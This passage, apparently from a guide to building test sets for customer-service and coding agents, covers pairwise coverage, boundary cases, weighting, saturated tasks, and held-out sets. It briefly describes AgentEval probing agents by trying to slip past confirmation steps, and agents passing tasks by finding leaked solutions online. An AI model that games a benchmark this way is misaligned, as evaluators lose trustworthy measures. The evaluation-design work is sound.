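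Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five factors with three values each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and each would need its own answer key. Software testers often use *pairwise coverage* instead, which requires every pair of values from different factors to appear together in at least one test. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, explains that this works because one or two particular values are enough to trigger most software failures. In a NASA database system, one value was enough for 67% of the failures, and tests of all pairs would have triggered 93%.

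Five factors form 10 pairs of factors, and each pair has 9 combinations of values, so there are 90 pairs to cover. Each task covers 10 of them. Nine tasks would be enough if none repeated a pair, but that is impossible with five factors. *Covering arrays on graphs*, a mathematical thesis, proves that the minimum is 11 and gives an arrangement that achieves it. Applied to the refund agent, the arrangement looks like this:

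| Task | Items returned | Paid with | Time of request | Customer's information | Order lookup tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Card | Early | Complete | Works |
| 2 | One | Gift card | Last day | Incomplete | Partial reply |
| 3 | All | Card | Last day | Incomplete | Fails once |
| 4 | Several | Both | Early | Incomplete | Fails once |
| 5 | Several | Gift card | Too late | Complete | Fails once |
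| 6 | Several | Gift card | Last day | Contradictory | Works |
| 7 | One | Both | Too late | Contradictory | Fails once |
| 8 | Several | Card | Too late | Contradictory | Partial reply |
| 9 | All | Gift card | Early | Contradictory | Partial reply |
| 10 | All | Both | Last day | Complete | Partial reply |
| 11 | All | Both | Too late | Incomplete | Works |

The last column describes the lookup tool because an agent that correctly refuses a late request never calls the refund tool. If the column described the refund tool, that tool's behavior would make no difference in tasks 5, 7, 8 and 11, and 12 of the 36 pairs that involve the tool would appear in the table but never happen in a trial.

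Some pairs may also be impossible, for example if the shop does not accept gift cards for certain products. Deleting a task that contains an impossible pair would lose the other nine pairs it covers. Testers therefore have to exclude impossible pairs before calculating the arrangement, a problem that *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) studies.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions at once. The 11 tasks contain only 110 of the 270 possible three-way combinations, or 41%. Suppose the agent divides a refund wrongly only when a customer who paid with both a card and a gift card returns several items and misremembers the price. Only task 4 has several items and both payment methods, but its customer's information is incomplete, not contradictory, so the set would miss the fault.

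Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise tests, which cover every pair of conditions, may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. That estimate comes from ordinary software, which usually gives the same result every time. An agent can pass a task by luck, so running each task only once may miss even a failure triggered by just two conditions.

The order of requests may matter too. If a customer wants a refund, an exchange and a new address in one conversation, two tasks with the requests in opposite orders will cover every pair of requests in both orders.

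Covering every pair of rules gives common and unlikely combinations equal weight. *IntellAgent* (2025), a system that generates customer conversations, instead uses a language model to rate how likely two rules are to come up together and picks likelier combinations more often. A team with real support tickets can count these combinations instead of using a model's estimates. Pairwise coverage is more useful for finding combinations that the tickets don't contain.

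### When the agent should not act

A task set that contains only requests to act favors agents that act too often. Anthropic faced this problem when it built tests for web search in Claude. If every question had required a search, the best strategy would have been to search every time, so Anthropic included both questions that need current information, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

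For the refund agent, the most revealing pairs of tasks fall just on either side of a rule. *AdaT²* (2026), a method for generating such tests, uses the term *boundary* for the line between requests that the agent must handle differently. In τ³-bench, for example, the banking agent may change a customer's account only if the customer correctly gives two of four personal details. A good set of tasks would include a customer who gives two correct details, a customer who gives only one, and a customer who gives two but gets one wrong.

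*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentEval, a program that looks for an agent's boundaries by talking to it. AgentEval holds a series of conversations and maps the steps that occur in them, such as asking for confirmation and completing a cancellation. It then writes tests that try to get past a step. A simulated customer might say "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation, or keep insisting after a refusal. The tests covered an average of 39 to 46 distinct boundaries for each of the four τ³-bench agents.

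AgentEval can help a team find rows missing from its coverage table, but it scores agents only on what they write. The team still needs an answer key to check whether the records changed.

Obeying a prohibition and finishing the job need separate scores. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 555 business tasks, 165 of which forbid a particular action or change. Across 16 runs, agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials on these 165 tasks but passed only 66.8% of the trials. In almost three quarters of the failed trials, the agent broke no prohibition but failed to do something the task required.

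A set needs these cases even though an agent that does nothing can pass some of them, as the airline tasks show. But adding unusual requests does not guarantee that a set will find faults. Yadav tested sets of 30 airline tasks against each of the seven faults. A set with only straightforward requests detected none of them, and twenty mixed sets made only 6 detections in 140 attempts. Five of the 6 were of the same fault, an agent that transferred every customer to a human.

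### Common requests and costly ones

A team that wants to predict how many customers its agent will satisfy should weight each kind of request by how often it occurs:

expected success rate = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_m s_m

Here wᵢ is the share of real requests that are of kind i, and sᵢ is the agent's success rate on them. Suppose the online shop's requests look like this:

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Success rate |
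|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 80% | 95% |
| Exchange | 19% | 90% |
| Refund over $1,000 | 1% | 50% |

The expected success rate is 93.6%. If the agent handled every large refund correctly, the rate would rise only to 94.1%. But at 10,000 requests a month, that half-point difference is 50 mishandled refunds a month, each of more than $1,000.

A set of 100 tasks in the same proportions would contain one large refund, which is too few to measure how well the agent handles large refunds. The team might add 30 more large refunds, but if it then averaged all 130 results, the score would fall to about 84%. That figure would describe neither the typical customer's experience nor the risk from large refunds. It is better to report the 93.6% and the 50% separately and set a minimum score for each.

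### How well do task sets match real work?

Public task sets are poor substitutes for a team's own data on what its customers ask for. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared 43 public sets with the US labor market in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). They used a language model to match samples of the tasks to occupations and skills in a government database, and people checked some of the matches.

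Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US jobs. Management made up only 1.4% of the tasks and legal work 0.3%, although people do most of the work in both fields on computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer work that is easy to describe and check. If so, requiring a checkable end state may lead test writers to leave out much valuable work.

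The number of tasks was a poor guide to their variety. GDPval's 220 tasks covered 47.8% of the work domains in the database, while WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks covered 8.7%. A domain counts as covered if at least one task falls within it, so these percentages don't measure how thoroughly a set tests each domain.

Task sets can also differ from real use within a single occupation. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examined 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents in JetBrains programming tools. In SWE-bench Pro, the agent receives one message, almost always a request for a new feature or a bug fix. The engineers' requests were much more varied, and in longer sessions the engineers moved between kinds of work. The paper concludes that no coding benchmark is realistic for everyone, and that benchmark builders should first choose a group of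 users and measure what they do.

Tasks can also come from real work. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) takes its projects from the remote freelance market. *K-Bench* (2026) uses requests that scientists and other users sent to a research agent, with the original wording and files. Of its 178 sessions, 125 included at least one file, which a test of text questions would have missed. But the set keeps only the first message of each session, so it does not test how an agent handles a correction or a change of plan.

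Collecting tasks from logs does not fill every row of a coverage table. *TraceDance* (2026) automatically builds tests of particular behaviors from records of deployed agents. It produced 107 sets with a median of 49 cases, but found only six cases in which an agent recognized that it had broken something that used to work. Logs also include only what people ask the current agent to do. If customers have learned that it can't handle exchanges, few will ask for one. Real requests are the best guide to the common cases, but a team has to write many of the rare ones itself.

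### Tasks that every agent passes

A task that every agent passes does not help rank them. Terminal-Bench's third version replaced many such tasks with harder ones from a wider range of work. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 (83.8% to 78.9%) and by 12.7 points on version 3.0 (33.8% to 21.1%). Some of the increase may come from the new kinds of work rather than the added difficulty.

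Easy tasks can hide progress as well. According to Anthropic, Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at short coding problems, but the model had improved mainly on longer and more complex work.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 removes a task as too easy, or *saturated*, only when every size of model in every family of the latest generation solves it in five out of five trials. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five in a row, but six such models have only a 4% chance of all doing so. The rule therefore removes few tasks that models still sometimes fail. Only two of the eight tasks that version 4.0 removed were saturated.

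This rule makes sense for a public ranking, but a team testing its own agent needs its easy tasks to detect regressions. The agent was already failing four of the seven airline tasks that involve cancellation, so those four could not reveal the loss of the tool.

Anthropic recommends two sets for this reason. A *capability set* contains tasks the agent often fails and shows whether it is improving. A *regression set* contains tasks it should almost always pass and shows whether an update has broken anything. As the agent improves, tasks move from the first set to the second. Combining the two sets into one score would hide a sudden failure on a task that had passed for months.

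### Public solutions and held-out tasks

An agent may pass a public task because the solution was in its model's training data or because the agent found it online during the trial. Terminal-Bench lets agents use the internet, since they would have it in real work, but tells them not to look for solutions to the tasks. Its developers call this instruction "surprisingly effective". They still removed two tasks from version 4.0 because solutions had become public.

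Developers can also keep some material private. One set in *MultiVerse*'s comparison has public questions, but the answers to 300 of them are private. In another, the programs that set up and solve the test tasks are private, but the grading programs are public, so anyone can read what the grader checks. All of *K-Bench*'s tasks are private, which protects them better but means outsiders can't check the answer keys for errors.

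A team's private tasks can become less useful even if they never leak, because developers adjust the agent until it passes them. The team should set aside some *held-out tasks* that nobody uses while improving the agent, and run them only before important releases. If the agent does much better on the tasks used in development than on held-out tasks of similar difficulty, the developers have probably tuned it too closely to the tasks they could see.

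The two sets should contain different situations, not just different names and amounts. For example, a late kettle return and a late toaster return belong in the same set. If developers study a held-out failure to fix it, that task should move to the regression set, and someone should write a new held-out task to replace it.
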